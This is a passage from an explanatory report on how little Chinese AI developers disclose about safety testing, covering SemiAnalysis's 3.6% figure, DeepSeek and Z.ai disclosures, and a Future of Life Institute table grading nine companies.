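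The right date to count from depends on who might use the model. Criminals can't run a Chinese model on their own computers until its weights are public, so a hospital preparing for that threat should count from the day of release. A government might get access as soon as the developer finishes training, so a military planner should count from then, although that date is much harder to discover.

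### What developers disclose about their tests

Outsiders can test a model they can download, but for an unreleased model they depend on the developer, and Chinese developers publish little. SemiAnalysis found that only 3.6% of 857 Chinese releases had a published safety result for that specific model, according to an October 2026 Reuters report carried by The Indian Express.

The method makes this share lower than many readers would expect. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the 857 releases included 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis didn't apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published thorough tests of only the largest, it would get credit for one of the eight releases. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety, because companies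 name and count their versions differently.

A company may have run tests without publishing the results. DeepSeek, for instance, states in a general document that it evaluates its models for safety and has people attack them to find weaknesses. SemiAnalysis didn't count statements like this because they give no result for a named model. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* raised the same difficulty in December 2025, when DeepSeek released V3.2 without mentioning any safety tests in the model's system card. Its author, Shakeel Hashim, thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but he couldn't know whether DeepSeek had checked.

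The Chinese government may be responsible for some of this lack of disclosure. Colville reports that Z.ai took down its public ledger of software flaws and now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Such findings are useful evidence of what a model can do on real software, so removing them makes it harder for outsiders to judge the next model.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades nine companies on their safety practices. Its July 2026 assessment used seven outside reviewers and 37 indicators. The table shows the overall grades and the grades in the two most relevant categories. Risk assessment covers dangerous-capability tests and outside testing, and information sharing includes reports of serious incidents.

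| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | United States and United Kingdom | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | D |
| xAI | United States | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- |
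| Mistral | France | F | F | D- |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, but so did Mistral, and xAI nearly failed. The grades also depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had to rely on public material. Z.ai answered but still got an F for risk assessment, which suggests that unanswered surveys don't fully explain the low grades. But the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so Z.ai got no credit for its staged release of GLM-5.3 in August.

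Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The objection is fair for businesses that want a safe product, but an attacker will leave the controls out.
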